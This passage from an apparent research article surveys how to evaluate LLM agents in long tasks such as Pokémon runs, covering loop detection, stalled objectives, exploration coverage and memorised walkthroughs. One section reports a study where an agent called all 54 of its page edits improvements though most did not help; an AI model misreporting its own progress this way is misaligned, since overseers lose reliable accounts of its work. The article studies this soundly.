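2. Combine these facts into a single key. Leave out the step number and the conversation history, which change at every step even in a loop.
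3. Count how many times the agent has returned to the same key within the last *W* actions.
4. Raise an alarm when the count reaches a chosen limit. Because the key includes the inventory and objectives, picking up an item or completing an objective starts a fresh count.
5. Look at the positions between returns. One position means that the agent is pushing against something, two mean that it is oscillating, and more mean that it is on a circuit.

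With a limit of three returns, the detector flags the agent on the four-tile ring at the twelfth move. The window must be at least the circuit length times the limit, so a 60-move circuit needs a window of 180 moves. The agent wastes three laps of that circuit before the detector flags it.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) uses a similar key, made from fields such as location, inventory, object states and available actions. The system counts how often the agent chooses the same action under the same key, and if that pair has already occurred twice, it intercepts the next attempt. An agent that returns to a junction and takes a different turning isn't intercepted.

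Simpler detectors make more mistakes. One formula in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports a loop whenever the same action appears twice within a window. This could work for an agent that searches the web, but in Pokémon it would report a loop whenever the character took two steps in the same direction. *DeLoop* also requires the same observation, which solves that problem for tools that return text. With screenshots, a detector that required an exact match would miss an agent standing still if a passer-by or moving water changed the picture.

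Legitimate backtracking is the main source of false alarms. An agent that explores a dead end has to walk back over the same tiles, so a single return to each tile is no cause for concern. Several trips through a central square to different parts of town can reach the limit on returns even if every trip is useful. *TIDE* (2026) deals with this by separating a cycle, in which the agent comes back to an earlier state and may then set off in a new direction, from a loop, in which it immediately repeats the same cycle.

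Training is harder to handle because players often walk back and forth in tall grass to meet wild Pokémon. This looks exactly like oscillation unless the key includes experience points. But if it does, an agent lost in the grass will reset the detector with every battle it wins. One way to avoid this is to include experience only when the current objective is to train.

The limit on repeated actions is partly a matter of judgment. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025), which examines agents on websites, treats three identical actions as more than normal human trial and error. It also checks agents after six identical actions to see whether they ever adapt. A limit of three is reasonable for clicking a dead link but too strict for a player walking through a busy town.

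Evaluators should also report what happens after a loop. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026) has models travel between Wikipedia pages by following links, and counts any return to a page as a loop. It reports how often loops occur, how often the model still reaches its destination afterwards, and the highest number of visits to one page. Models that left a direct path rarely recovered in the more complex cases. The low recovery rate is probably due in part to difficulty, since models are also most likely to go wrong on the hardest routes.

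### Which remedies work

A map that records explored areas helps an agent that forgets where it has been, and can also make up for weak vision. GPT-5.1 finished Pokémon Crystal in 108 hours and 9,454 steps, using a map that filled in as it explored and prompts to explore thoroughly first. Opus 4.5, which had no such map, had used 48,854 steps without finishing the shorter Pokémon Red. The models, games and harnesses all differed, so the comparison is only suggestive evidence that maps help.

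Pathfinding helps an agent that has a destination. Several teams that finished the PokéAgent speedrun used it, including Deepest, whose pathfinder accounted for one-way ledges and characters standing in the way. But pathfinding alone isn't enough, as the coding agents showed. Outside Claude's gym, a pathfinder that treated the tree as a wall would have found no route to the door. That would have been a useful clue that something had to be removed, but only if the map was complete. A tool limited to explored tiles, such as Deepest's, can't distinguish a blocked route from an undiscovered one.

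Rules can also stop the agent from repeating itself. *The Irrational Machine* forbids an immediate return to the previous position, makes recently visited places slightly less attractive, and makes the program take several steps in one direction when it detects a loop. Together, these changes ended the oscillation in its navigation program. A ban on immediate reversal alone does not stop an agent from circling the same four tiles, however, and penalties can hinder progress when an agent is learning. Hamburg PokéRunners tried negative rewards, including a penalty for each step, and found that their agent kept to safe behaviour and stopped progressing. They kept only positive rewards, including one for exploring new coordinates.

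The April PokeGym paper has the most direct test of how to free a stuck agent. Whenever GPT-5.2 made three ineffective moves in a row, the software intervened in one of several ways. Forcing the model to take three steps back raised average success from 58.7% to 62.2%. On navigation tasks, success rose from 31.7% to 40.0%, and the average number of steps fell from 101 to 62. Success on the mixed tasks fell slightly. The overall gain is small enough to be due to chance, since each task had only five trials.

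Merely telling GPT-5.2 that it was stuck lowered its success rate by 15 points, to 43.3%, and it did worse on all three types of task. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model had often already detected that it was stuck but lacked a way to escape. That would explain why the message didn't help, but not why success fell. The message may have led the model to abandon plans that would have worked with a small correction.

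Self-critique, in which a model reviews its recent play before acting, had similarly uneven results. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's average success from 58.7% to 65.9%, mostly because navigation success rose from 45% to 60%. GPT-5.2 barely changed. Qwen3.5-Plus's navigation success fell from 51.7% to 41.7%, and no model improved on the mixed tasks.

GraphEvo reviews several attempts at a task and can then write an escape sequence, such as two steps back, a right turn and a step forward, which the model can use as a single action. Without these sequences, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 60.2% to 50.4%, and its ineffective move rate rose from 5.6% to 7.8%.

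## Stalled objectives

An agent can stop making progress without repeating its actions. While Gemini 2.5 Pro was looking for TEA in Pokémon Blue, it could have searched a different building every time, and a loop detector would not have flagged this. The objective had stalled because the parts of the game it depended on stayed the same, even though the agent kept working towards it.

### Defining a stall

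To detect a stall, an evaluator has to decide what counts as progress on an objective and how long to wait for it. If the objective last advanced at step *τ* and the limit is *L* steps, the objective has stalled at step *t* when

*t* − *τ* > *L*

Progress should mean an event that the game records and whose effect normally lasts, such as picking up a key, beating a trainer or reaching a new floor. Money, position and open doors are poor measures because an agent can change them repeatedly without advancing, for example by opening and shutting the same door fifty times.

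The limit should come from runs that achieved the same objective with a similar harness and the same definition of a step. Suppose 20 runs got the key, and 19 of them took fewer than 2,200 steps. With a limit of 2,200, about one successful run in twenty would set off a false alarm. If many other runs were censored before they got the key, the limit should come from a Kaplan–Meier estimate instead, or it will probably be too short.

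An agent that passes the limit has taken longer than nearly all successful runs. It may still succeed, so the alarm is a reason to check what the agent is doing, not to record a failure.

### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

Agents usually write down what they think they have achieved. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, July 2026) tested how reliable such reports are, using a web page rather than a game. An agent repeatedly edited a sign-up page to get more visitors to register, and a simulator that the agent could not access counted how many simulated visitors did so.

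The agent made 54 changes in the main experiment and called every one an improvement, but 30 of them (56%) did not raise the number of sign-ups.

Park and Choi compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change: the agent's own judgment, the judgment of a stronger model that read the page and the edits, and the measured number of sign-ups. They ran each method three times, with six changes per run, starting from about 33 sign-ups. The sign-up figures below are averages over the three runs.

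| Basis for the decision | Changes kept, of 18 | Kept without benefit | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's verdict | 18 | 10 | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model's verdict | 9 | 4 | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 8 | 0 | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The zero in the last row is true by definition, because the rule kept only changes that raised sign-ups. The stronger model kept 4 of the 10 changes that didn't help and rejected 3 of the 8 that did. It was more critical than the agent, but it couldn't predict from the page how visitors would react.

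On a second task, success meant meeting five written requirements, such as including an email field. The stronger model made no mistakes, because it could check the requirements on the page. The agent's own verdict was still wrong about half the time.

This was a small pilot with one agent model, and the size of the effect depends on the simulator. The simulated visitors responded to only four features, such as page size and the number of steps, so a persuasive customer quote counted only as extra text. The sign-up count could also be misleading. Removing the email verification step raised the count, but the stronger model rejected this change, which seems sensible, because it would bring in unverified sign-ups.

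Outside evidence is easy to get in games, since the evaluation software can read from the game's memory whether the agent has the key. A second model that reviews the agent's play needs this information too. If it reads only the agent's notes, it has the same problem the stronger model had with the sign-up page.

### Four mechanisms

An alarm doesn't show why an objective has stalled, and the remedy depends on the cause. An evaluator who can reload a saved game can test a suspected cause by changing one thing and letting the agent continue.

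| Mechanism | Sign in the record | Change to test from a saved game |
|---|---|---|
| A false belief kept in memory | The notes contradict the game state | Correct the notes |
| Switching between goals | The agent keeps changing objectives before finishing any | Fix one objective for a set time |
| Persisting with a failed plan | The plan stays the same after repeated failure | Require a different plan |
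| A position from which the goal is out of reach | No sequence of moves leads to the goal | Restart or load an earlier save |

### False notes in the Cinnabar Mansion

The Cinnabar Mansion in Pokémon Red is a ruined building where the player has to find the Secret Key, which opens the local gym. Pressing a switch opens some of the barriers in the way and closes others, and pressing it again reverses the change.

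Claude Opus 4.5 spent about 112,000 steps there, nearly half of the 230,000 it had taken by the time it was stuck in Victory Road. At the run's average pace, that is more than a month of play. The model couldn't connect its switch presses with the state of the barriers. It also kept writing its mistakes into its notes, which could mislead the next attempt.

Agents can easily take bad notes on this puzzle. For example, an agent might press a switch, find the east barrier open and write that the switch opens it. The next press closes the barrier. The agent may then record that its first note was wrong, or that a different switch controls the barrier. A useful note needs to list which barriers are open in each setting and which setting is current.

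Opus 4.5 took better notes in the Safari Zone, which it had reached just before. It searched the area fairly systematically and finished in about 8,000 steps. When it later had to return for an item it had ignored, it used its notes to get back quickly. The Safari Zone's layout doesn't change, so a correct note about it stays correct.

Opus 4.5's weak vision, rather than its notes, may have been the original problem in the Mansion. If it misread which barriers were open, its notes would have been wrong too. Replaying the Mansion from a saved game with correct notes would help separate the two explanations. If the model then got through, its false notes were probably the main obstacle.

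Opus 4.5 eventually found the key, though to people following the run it looked more like luck than understanding. Viewers had repeatedly written the run off and called for the developer to step in, so persistence did work, but it took a very large number of steps. Opus 4.6 later took only about 30,000 steps to get from the start of the game to Victory Road, which comes after the Mansion. Judged against that run, a limit of 30,000 steps for the Mansion alone would have been generous, and it would still have flagged the stall with 82,000 steps to go.

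### Changing goals too often or too rarely

Claude Opus 4.7, which finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, was quicker to give up on something that wasn't working. This helped within a puzzle, where it would try another tactic, but less so when it left a dungeon it could have finished. For example, it left Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, to get a move that lights the way, although its harness already marked the walkable tiles.

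The order of events in the run shows that Opus 4.7 did other tasks between entering a dungeon and finishing it more often than earlier Claude models did, and each detour added travel time. Leaving sometimes set earlier models back further, because they could escape from a cave with a move called Dig, which also reset the cave's puzzles. Opus 4.7 never had a Pokémon that knew Dig.

Other agents have the opposite problem and stay with a plan long after it has failed. Karten and colleagues describe both habits among the failure patterns they associate with different model families:

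- Claude models followed wrong paths for long periods once false information had entered their context.
- Gemini models went back and forth between contradictory goals.
- GPT models kept to poor plans for hours or days.
- Qwen models got caught in repeated damage calculations, even rechecking basics such as how water does against fire.

Karten and colleagues give no rates for these patterns, so we can't tell how common each one was or how much the harness contributed. The Qwen pattern comes from battles, where the model kept calculating as the fight moved on, and may not apply to long journeys. The patterns also overlap across model families. Gemini's search for TEA is one of the best-documented cases of a false belief kept in memory, and a Claude model kept leaving dungeons half finished.

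One possible safeguard is to give each plan a budget of steps. The agent has to keep to the plan until it succeeds, learns something that rules the plan out, or uses up the budget. If the plan has not succeeded by then, the agent has to try a different one. A budget that is too small will cause more switching, so its size should also be based on successful runs.

### Positions that are already lost

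Sometimes the goal has become impossible to reach from the current position. *LongPuzzleBench* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, September 2026) tests whether agents notice this. The benchmark has 114 levels in six puzzle games, which the agent plays from screenshots by clicking and dragging.

In one of the games, Bolt Unscrew, the player moves screws into free holes to release boards. Moving a screw without releasing a board uses up a hole, and once no hole is free, the level is lost. The game shows no sign of the loss except that further moves have no effect.

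The researchers saved 24 lost positions from the hard levels and had GPT-5.6 Sol continue from each one for up to five minutes, under three conditions:

| Extra information for the agent | Restarted promptly | Returned to a playable board | Finished the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 24 | 8 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| The position is lost and requires recovery | 22 of 24 | 23 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| The same, plus the name of the restart button | 22 of 24 | 22 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

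Without a hint, the agent attributed the problem to its own clicking in 16 of the 24 runs and tried other targets. That explanation is reasonable at first but becomes less plausible with each failed click. Naming the restart button in the hint did not help further, so the agent's main difficulty was recognising that the position was lost.

Most recoveries didn't last. Of the 45 runs that returned to a playable board after a hint, 34 reached a new dead end, typically about two minutes later. Zhang and colleagues then ran 81 more attempts with three models and a second game. No model finished a level in those either, for a total of 0 completions in 153 attempts. In the second game, no model got back to a playable board.

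The five-minute limit probably explains part of this result. No run in the original test got beyond 24 actions, and the known solution to the first hard level takes 16 moves, so an agent that restarted late had little room for error. When the researchers started the model from solvable positions, it finished 19 of 24 runs, but those positions were partway through a known solution. In the main benchmark, where it had an hour for the whole set, GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the eight hard levels. However, a lack of time doesn't explain why the model moved into another dead end in 34 runs.

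Remembering the failed attempt didn't help either. In a separate test, agents restarted with their history erased, with their full history, or with a summary they had written of what went wrong. None of the 126 retries finished the level. Of the first 72, 79% ended in exactly the same dead end as before. In all 24 summaries from that set, the agents blamed clicking errors or missing observations and did not identify the lack of free holes.

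The one human player in the study also reached dead ends, in 52 of 69 attempts at Bolt Unscrew levels, but still solved every level. On the fourth hard level, the human and GPT-6 Astra both began by filling all the free holes without releasing a board. The human then tried a different opening and won on the third attempt. Astra, in a version of the test that let it run code, made the same mistake in its first five attempts and won on the eighth. This compares only one run by each player, but it shows that a useful lesson from failure would have to change the opening.

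Abandoning the whole task can be worse than persisting. After 15 minutes, GPT-5.6 Terra had completed 53.6% of the main benchmark's levels and Qwen3.8 Flash had completed 31.5%. Terra ended all nine of its incomplete sessions by quitting, while Qwen kept playing and finished with 67.2% of levels completed, compared with Terra's 61.3%.

### Attributing failures

Finding the cause of a stall by hand is slow, because the record of one run can contain thousands of steps. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, used a language model as a judge to label failures on a larger scale. Their benchmark, HORIZON, covers websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robot arms, but no games. It has seven categories:

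- **Environment:** the surroundings change or behave unexpectedly, and the agent fails to notice or cope.
- **Instruction:** the task is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- **False assumption:** the agent treats an unchecked belief as fact.
- **Planning error:** the agent chooses the wrong steps, order or action.
- **Catastrophic forgetting:** the agent stops applying an earlier constraint, sometimes while it is still in the context window.
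- **Memory limitation:** information the agent needs has dropped out of its context or summaries.
- **History error accumulation:** an early mistake carries over into later steps and grows.

Wang and colleagues collected 3,132 runs by GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, of which 1,995 failed. (One caption lists more than 3,100 failures, but that is the total number of runs.) Planning errors were the largest category of failure for both models, at 65% for GPT-5-mini and 47% for Claude.

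Memory limitation accounted for 18% of GPT-5-mini's failures and only 2% of Claude's. This does not necessarily conflict with the PokéAgent observation about Claude, because losing information is different from keeping false information, and the tasks were different too. The combined share of failures from memory limitation, forgetting and false assumptions is uncertain, because the paper's main chart shows 27.5% but the figures for the two models work out at about 15%.

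The "planning error" category is too broad to guide repairs. It could include an agent that keeps changing goals, one that repeats a failed plan and one that plays itself into a dead end, but these need different remedies.

A run's failure can also have several causes. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but their rule is to label each example with the cause closest to the point where the run went wrong. Two of their examples show how arbitrary this choice can be. In both, an agent reads that a cancelled order came to $365.42, then browses video games instead of reporting the amount. The researchers attribute one failure to an accumulation of earlier mistakes and the other to not retaining the amount in memory.

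The judge labelled only about one of the 1,995 failures as history error accumulation. That is surprising for long tasks, where early mistakes have plenty of time to spread. The judge may have labelled such runs by the last error in the chain.

The first visible error may not be the decisive one either. In Bolt Unscrew, the first sign of trouble is a click that does nothing, but the agent lost the level when it filled the last hole. A better test is to go back to the suspected error, correct it and replay the rest several times:

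effect of the error = success rate after correcting it − success rate without the correction

Zhang and colleagues did something similar in Maze Paint, a game in which the player slides around a maze to colour every cell. They compared an inefficient move with the best available move from the same position. The success rates were almost the same, at 3 and 4 out of 27, which suggests that many small inefficiencies caused the failures rather than any one bad move. The sample is small, but if that explanation is right, a judge asked to name a single decisive error in such a run would have no correct answer to give.

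Finally, a model judge needs checking against people. Wang and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the share of runs on which two labellers agree, and *p*ₑ is the share expected by chance. Kappa was 0.61 between two experts and 0.84 between the judge and one human labeller. If chance agreement were 35%, for example, the experts would have agreed on about 75% of the runs, and the judge and the human labeller on about 90%.

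The judge's higher number shows only that it labels much as one person does, not that it is more accurate than the experts. Both comparisons used just 40 runs, about 2% of the number of failures, so the rarer categories probably had few examples or none. Using the judge on Pokémon runs would require a new check, with several people labelling games and enough examples of each kind of stall.

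## Missed exploration

An agent can also stall on an objective because it lacks something it could have obtained. For example, a locked door might need a key that is on the floor of a back room. The agent could fail to enter the room, enter it and mistake the key for part of the carpet, or recognise the key and leave it there because it looks unimportant. The door stays shut in each case, so a milestone count gives the same score, but a map of unvisited rooms would help only the agent that never went in.

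### The Card Key in Silph Co.

Claude Opus 4.5 seems to have made all three mistakes in Pokémon Red. Silph Co. is an office building with many floors, and the player can't get through it without the Card Key, which lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in the building, compared with 29,000 for the whole run up to that point.

Opus 4.5 treated items on the ground as worthless and often failed to notice them, although the harness marked them with a small text label. For weeks, it searched the floors repeatedly. The Card Key rarely came into view, and when it did, the model ignored it, often because it mistook the key for an unimportant person. Then, on one trip, it picked up the key for no reason apparent to people following the run.

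Checking would have taken few steps, because the player only has to walk up to an object and press a button. If the building had 60 unidentified objects and each took 20 steps to check, all of them would have taken 1,200 steps, or about 2% of the steps Opus 4.5 took there.

An agent can also have the right item but not see where to use it. Opus 4.7 later mistook a door in Silph Co. for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out how to use the Card Key. It gave up, did something else, and solved the problem when it came back.

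### How much of the world the agent has seen

Coverage is the share of reachable places that the agent has visited. A harness that logs tiles can compute it easily if the evaluator has a complete map. The evaluator should count only places the agent could reach at that point in the game, so that an agent without the Card Key doesn't lose credit for every room behind a locked door.

In *Look Before You Leap*, Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026) extend coverage to objects and what the agent can do with them. They list facts that a competent explorer should discover and score the agent by the share it discovers. They placed each model in three text worlds, which involved household chores, science experiments and crafting, and gave it no task and up to 100 steps. On average, Opus 4.5 discovered 89.5% of the facts, GPT-4.1 49.3%, and the small model Qwen3-4B 28.5%. A text world names its objects, so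 the agent doesn't have to recognise them in a picture, which may be why Opus 4.5 did better here than in Silph Co.

Each explorer then summarised what it had learned, and Qwen3-4B used the summary while attempting tasks. Opus 4.5's summaries raised Qwen3-4B's success rate by 8.6 percentage points on average, while Qwen3-4B's own summaries lowered it by 2.2. Shallow exploration can therefore be worse than none, perhaps because incomplete notes mislead the agent. Training can make exploration even shallower. When reinforcement learning rewarded Qwen3-4B only for completing tasks, its average coverage fell to 18.8%. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) saw a related narrowing of exploration in unfamiliar puzzle games, which they reduced by first training models to predict how the game would respond (*Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?*).

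Coverage is a poor score on its own. In a building with 20 rooms, an agent that searches 19 and misses the one with the key has 95% coverage, while an agent that goes straight to the key has 5%. An agent could also enter all 20 rooms without picking up the key.

Coverage also does not measure wasted effort. So *MNIST-PRO* (2026), in which models explore an image of a handwritten digit without seeing all of it at once, reports revisits as well. On its second level, with a grid map, Claude Fable 5 covered 76.6% of the digit's strokes and had a low revisit rate. GPT-5.6 Terra averaged 61.4 moves with a revisit rate of 46.1%.

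Visiting everything before starting on the task is usually inefficient, because it uses up time the agent needs later. *MLFM* (2025) tested this trade-off with an agent that searches for objects within a time limit. The agent both explored and pursued likely targets for a set share of each episode, then only pursued targets. It succeeded in 43.6% of episodes when the first phase took 40% of the time, but in 39.7% when it took 80%. With the longer phase, the agent headed for the wrong object on its map less often, but the share of failures caused by running out of time rose from 51% to 63%. The best share depends on the task. A thorough search of every floor in Silph Co. would have been well worth the steps, because nothing else could replace the Card Key.

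### Seen but not used

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents find a solution separately from how often they use it. They put complete solutions to software and office tasks where agents would come across them. The discovery rate was the share of runs in which the solution appeared in the agent's input, and the interaction rate was the share in which the agent opened, ran or requested it.

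On command-line tasks, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b came across the solution in 81.2% of runs and interacted with it in 37.1%. On tasks involving everyday apps, the help text listed a command and described it as returning the complete solution. The model saw this listing in 97.5% of runs but used the command in only 0.5%.

A second model then read the agent's reasoning in the runs where the agent had seen the solution but not acted on it. On the command-line tasks, gpt-oss-120b never mentioned the solution in half of these runs, and in another 45% it mentioned it but made no plan to look at it. These categories roughly separate failing to notice the solution from failing to test it, although a model can notice something without writing it down.

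The agent rarely seems to have left the file called "solution" alone on purpose, although it could have had a good reason to, since using the file might be cheating. The second model found no run in which the agent suspected a trap, and only about 5% in which it preferred its own approach. When the researchers prompted gpt-oss-120b, right after it saw the file, to consider whether anything it had observed was relevant, the interaction rate rose to 53.3%. This suggests that inattention was a large part of the problem. gpt-oss-120b dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

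A more curious agent isn't always more successful. On a set of programming tasks, adding a file-editing tool to gpt-oss-120b's harness raised the model's success rate from 46.9% to 50.9% but lowered its interaction rate from 17.4% to 11.3%. Engländer and colleagues suggest that agents with a dedicated tool start using it without first examining their surroundings.

In games with points, an evaluator can also work out how much each kind of failure cost. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (2025) compares the agent with a player who makes perfect use of whatever the agent discovered. If *R* is the agent's reward, *R*_found is what that player would earn and *R*_max is the most anyone could earn, then

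*R*_max − *R* = (*R*_max − *R*_found) + (*R*_found − *R*)

Suppose the game offers 100 points, the agent's discoveries are worth 60 and the agent earns 45. It lost 40 points by not finding things and 15 by not using what it found. This split depends on what counts as a discovery. In Silph Co., the Card Key could count as discovered when it first appeared on the screen or only when Opus 4.5 recognised it as an item. Points lost by overlooking the key would count as a failure to use a discovery under the first definition and a failure to make one under the second.

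### The switches in Victory Road

Even a full record of a run may not show whether an agent failed to notice something or failed to act on it. Opus 4.6 was stuck for months in Victory Road, where the player has to push boulders onto floor switches.

One explanation is that Opus 4.6 couldn't see the switches, whereas Opus 4.7 could. Opus 4.6 solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every available tile, which it would hardly have needed to do if it had known where the switch was. The later puzzles had too many tiles for this to work well.

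A viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 noticed the switch as a distinctive tile and considered what it might be, but then did not pursue the question. Sometimes it mistook the switch for an item, and it tended to ignore items. At other times it dismissed the tile as decoration. Occasionally it guessed correctly and pushed the boulder onto the switch on purpose. It also wrote a note about what a switch looked like, which helped with later puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory.

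If this is right, the main problem was reasoning, and bad memory management contributed. A player looking for somewhere to push a boulder should suspect the one walkable tile that looks different from the rest. Opus 4.7's success would then be weaker evidence of improved vision than it first appears. Neither account is conclusive, because the person who blames vision didn't follow Opus 4.6's run closely and the viewer who disagrees is relying on memory.

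An evaluator could use a saved game to test the two explanations. Before Opus 4.6 moves, the evaluator would ask it to list every floor tile that looks unusual. If it leaves out the switch in most attempts, vision is probably the problem. If it lists the switch but still pushes the boulder elsewhere, the evaluator would tell it that one of the tiles is a switch, without saying which. A sudden improvement would mean that it could see the tile but hadn't realized it was a switch.

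### Untested rules

Ideas are harder to count than rooms or objects. *ODYSSEYARENA* (Xu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can discover hidden rules in four kinds of task: turning on a set of lights, trading shares, running a power grid, and installing compatible packages for a software project.

In the lights task, a light responds only when certain others are on or off. Suppose light 3 needs light 2 on and light 1 off. With light 1 off, the agent turns on light 2, finds that light 3 now works, and concludes that only light 2 matters. Trying light 3 with both lights on would expose the mistake, but more attempts with light 1 off would not. An evaluator should therefore count how many of the four on/off combinations of lights 1 and 2 the agent has tried, rather than its total attempts.

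That count needs careful interpretation when results involve chance. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models a fixed number of noisy measurements to find the best candidate in a simulated laboratory. Three used most of them to retest candidates, while one, on artificial data, relied too heavily on single readings. Giving the models a list of untried candidates reduced the excessive retesting, and on real protein data it helped two of them make much better final choices. The right amount of repetition in a game also depends on chance, since a second attempt to catch a wild Pokémon may succeed after the first fails, but walking into the same wall again will not.

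Xu and colleagues manually analysed 47 failed Gemini 3 Pro runs. They found limited exploration in 38, memory faults in 27, repeated invalid actions in 13 and poor planning in only two. At least 18 runs must have had both limited exploration and memory faults. Planning errors were the largest category in HORIZON, but it used different tasks and definitions.

Another of their experiments supports the view that discovering the rules was the main difficulty. When they told Gemini 3 Pro the rules, its success rate rose from 44% to 100% on the lights and from 66% to 97% on the software projects. But on the power grid it fell from 30% to 17%, so knowing the rules was not enough there. More steps wouldn't have helped much on the lights and software tasks, where most models' success rates levelled off well before the limit.

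Unlike video games, these tasks have no character to move, no map and no pictures to interpret, and in the lights task the agent can see the state of every light. "Limited exploration" here therefore means that the agent leaves rules untested. The runs also end after at most 120 or 200 steps, far fewer than Opus 4.5 took in one building.

The harness may have caused some of the failures. It gave the model its past actions and their results but removed its earlier reasoning, so the model had to reconstruct any hypothesis it had been testing. The 47 runs are about a quarter of the 192 that Gemini 3 Pro failed on the lights, power grid and software tasks, so the proportions might differ in the rest.

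### Starting from a slow route

An agent may also stop exploring because it already has something that works. In one task in *Failing to Explore* (2026), models had to find the highest point of a hidden landscape with a limited number of queries. They often settled on a minor peak early and used most of their remaining queries nearby. Simple programs that explored first and then concentrated on the best area did better at every query limit.

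SpeedrunBench shows how strong this effect can be. Besides the real-time runs, Fujinuma and colleagues had agents plan a whole run in advance by listing the button presses for every frame. Software replays the list and reports how many frames the character took to reach the goal or, if it failed, how far it got. The agent then edits the list and tries again, for 200 turns.

The researchers used the first level of SuperTux, an open-source game similar to Super Mario Bros. Some agents started from scratch, and others started from a seed, a working but slow route of 9,498 frames that GPT-5.6 Sol had produced while playing from screenshots. In a third set-up, agents started from the same seed but could score up to 200 of their own trial routes in each turn. The table gives the number of frames in each model's best run.

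| Model | From nothing | From the seed | From the seed, with trial scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1,918 | 9,428 | 1,847 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1,951 | 9,094 | not reported |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1,980 | 9,123 | 2,009 |
| GLM 5.3 | 2,087 | 8,412 | not reported |
| Kimi K3 | 2,432 | 9,280 | 1,930 |
| GLM 5.2 | never finished | 8,887 | 2,228 |

Without trial scoring, every agent that started from the seed stayed within 12% of it. Five of the six models that started from nothing found routes 3.8 to 4.9 times as fast as the routes they found when they started from the seed.

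The seeded agents' behavior resembles anchoring, the human tendency to keep estimates too close to the first number seen. These agents had as many turns as the others and could have discarded the seed and started again. Five of the models found a fast route within 200 turns, so a small budget alone can't explain why their seeded agents stayed near the slow one.

But the seed can't fully explain it either, because all four models tested moved away from the seed when they had trial scoring. DeepSeek-V4-Pro came within 7% of the human record. Trial scoring probably helps because large changes to a working route are risky. If the character jumps half a second earlier, every later button press happens in a different place, and the run may end in a pit. An agent that gets one result per turn has reason to make small, safe edits, while an agent with 200 trials can make a large change and fix what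 it breaks before submitting.

Trial scoring also increased the budget from 200 scored routes to as many as 40,000. Reports of this kind of test therefore need to include how many routes the agent could score, as well as how many turns it had. In Super Mario Land, GLM 5.2 came within 3% of the record after scoring about 220,000 routes over 114 hours. That is more than five times the 40,000 routes that 200 turns would allow, so this run can't be compared directly with the SuperTux ones.

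A known route can still be useful, as with GLM 5.2 on SuperTux. In the maze game Astray, when agents couldn't open the game or its documentation, GPT-5.6 Sol took 2,338 frames without a starting route, slower than the 1,697-frame seed route. In Mario Kart 64, no model finished without a starting route. Models given a working route did finish, but none used the shortcut that lets the human record holder skip most of the track.

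## Memorised walkthroughs and unfamiliar games

An agent often starts a famous game with a route already memorised, because its model was trained on walkthroughs, wikis and forum posts about the game. Researchers call this contamination. It matters most when people cite performance in a game as evidence that a model can explore, since an agent that can recall an item's location doesn't have to search for it.

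### What a model may already know

Only some kinds of knowledge would spoil a test of exploration:

| Knowledge | Example from Pokémon Red | Would a first-time human player have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plot order | An errand for Professor Oak comes before the first gym | No |
| Item locations | Which floor of Silph Co. has the Card Key | No |
| Puzzle solutions | Where to push each boulder in Victory Road | No |
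| Rules | Water attacks do extra damage to fire Pokémon | Partly, from the manual |
| Genre habits | Talk to everyone, and come back later to a blocked road | Yes, after playing similar games |

In a test of exploration, an agent that remembers the plot order, item locations or puzzle solutions is effectively cheating, because players explore to find these out. Whether it is fair to know the rules in advance depends on the game. A beginner can look them up in Pokémon, but in ARC-AGI-3 the player is supposed to discover them. Habits learned from other games in the genre are fair in most tests, because the people who set the human baseline have them too.

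The same memories can be legitimate in a different test. Human speedrunners know their route by heart, so if a benchmark compares models with them, there is little reason to object to a model knowing the route too. Memories also don't always help, as when Gemini's long search for TEA began with a memory of the wrong version of the game.

### An item named 141 turns early

When Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had beaten Pokémon FireRed from screenshots, it gave no step count, cost or number of attempts. Qingze Hu's blog post *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* describes an independent test from July 2026. On each turn, the model received one screenshot and its own notes, and could only press buttons or rewrite the notes. A summary replaced the conversation every 20 turns. The game was a Chinese fan translation and kept running while the model computed its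 next action.

Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. At the 2,000-turn limit it was on the next route, and the total cost was $73.50. FireRed has eight badges, so this confirms only the first part of Anthropic's claim. Hu estimates that a full game would take tens of thousands of turns and cost a few thousand dollars, but the estimate assumes a steady pace through dungeons where earlier agents got stuck for weeks.

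Hu then read the model's reasoning and notes. At turn 78, before its first battle, Fable 5 wrote that it should go to Viridian City, get Oak's Parcel from the shop and take it back to Professor Oak in exchange for the Pokédex. A shop clerk gave it the parcel at turn 219. The game hadn't shown the item's name by turn 78, so the model must have remembered it.

The system prompt told Fable 5 not to rely on its memory of Pokémon games. Hu argues that no prompt could fully enforce this, because a model needs some memory of games even to recognise a health bar. Fable 5 did check its predictions against the screen, which is probably the most such an instruction can achieve.

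Fable 5 knew the plot but still navigated slowly. It needed about 700 turns to get from beating the trainers in Viridian Forest to reaching the next city, although it spent some of them catching a Pikachu. It also didn't note that ledges can only be crossed downwards until it had bumped into one.

A later run suggests that Fable 5's knowledge of other Pokémon games is about as good. In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only* (Hu), the model won its first badge at around turn 1,110. Before entering a forest, it predicted a fight with a villain and a meeting with a researcher. It did not specify which of two villain teams would appear, since that depends on the version, and it called the game Ruby throughout.

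### A Pokémon game without a known walkthrough

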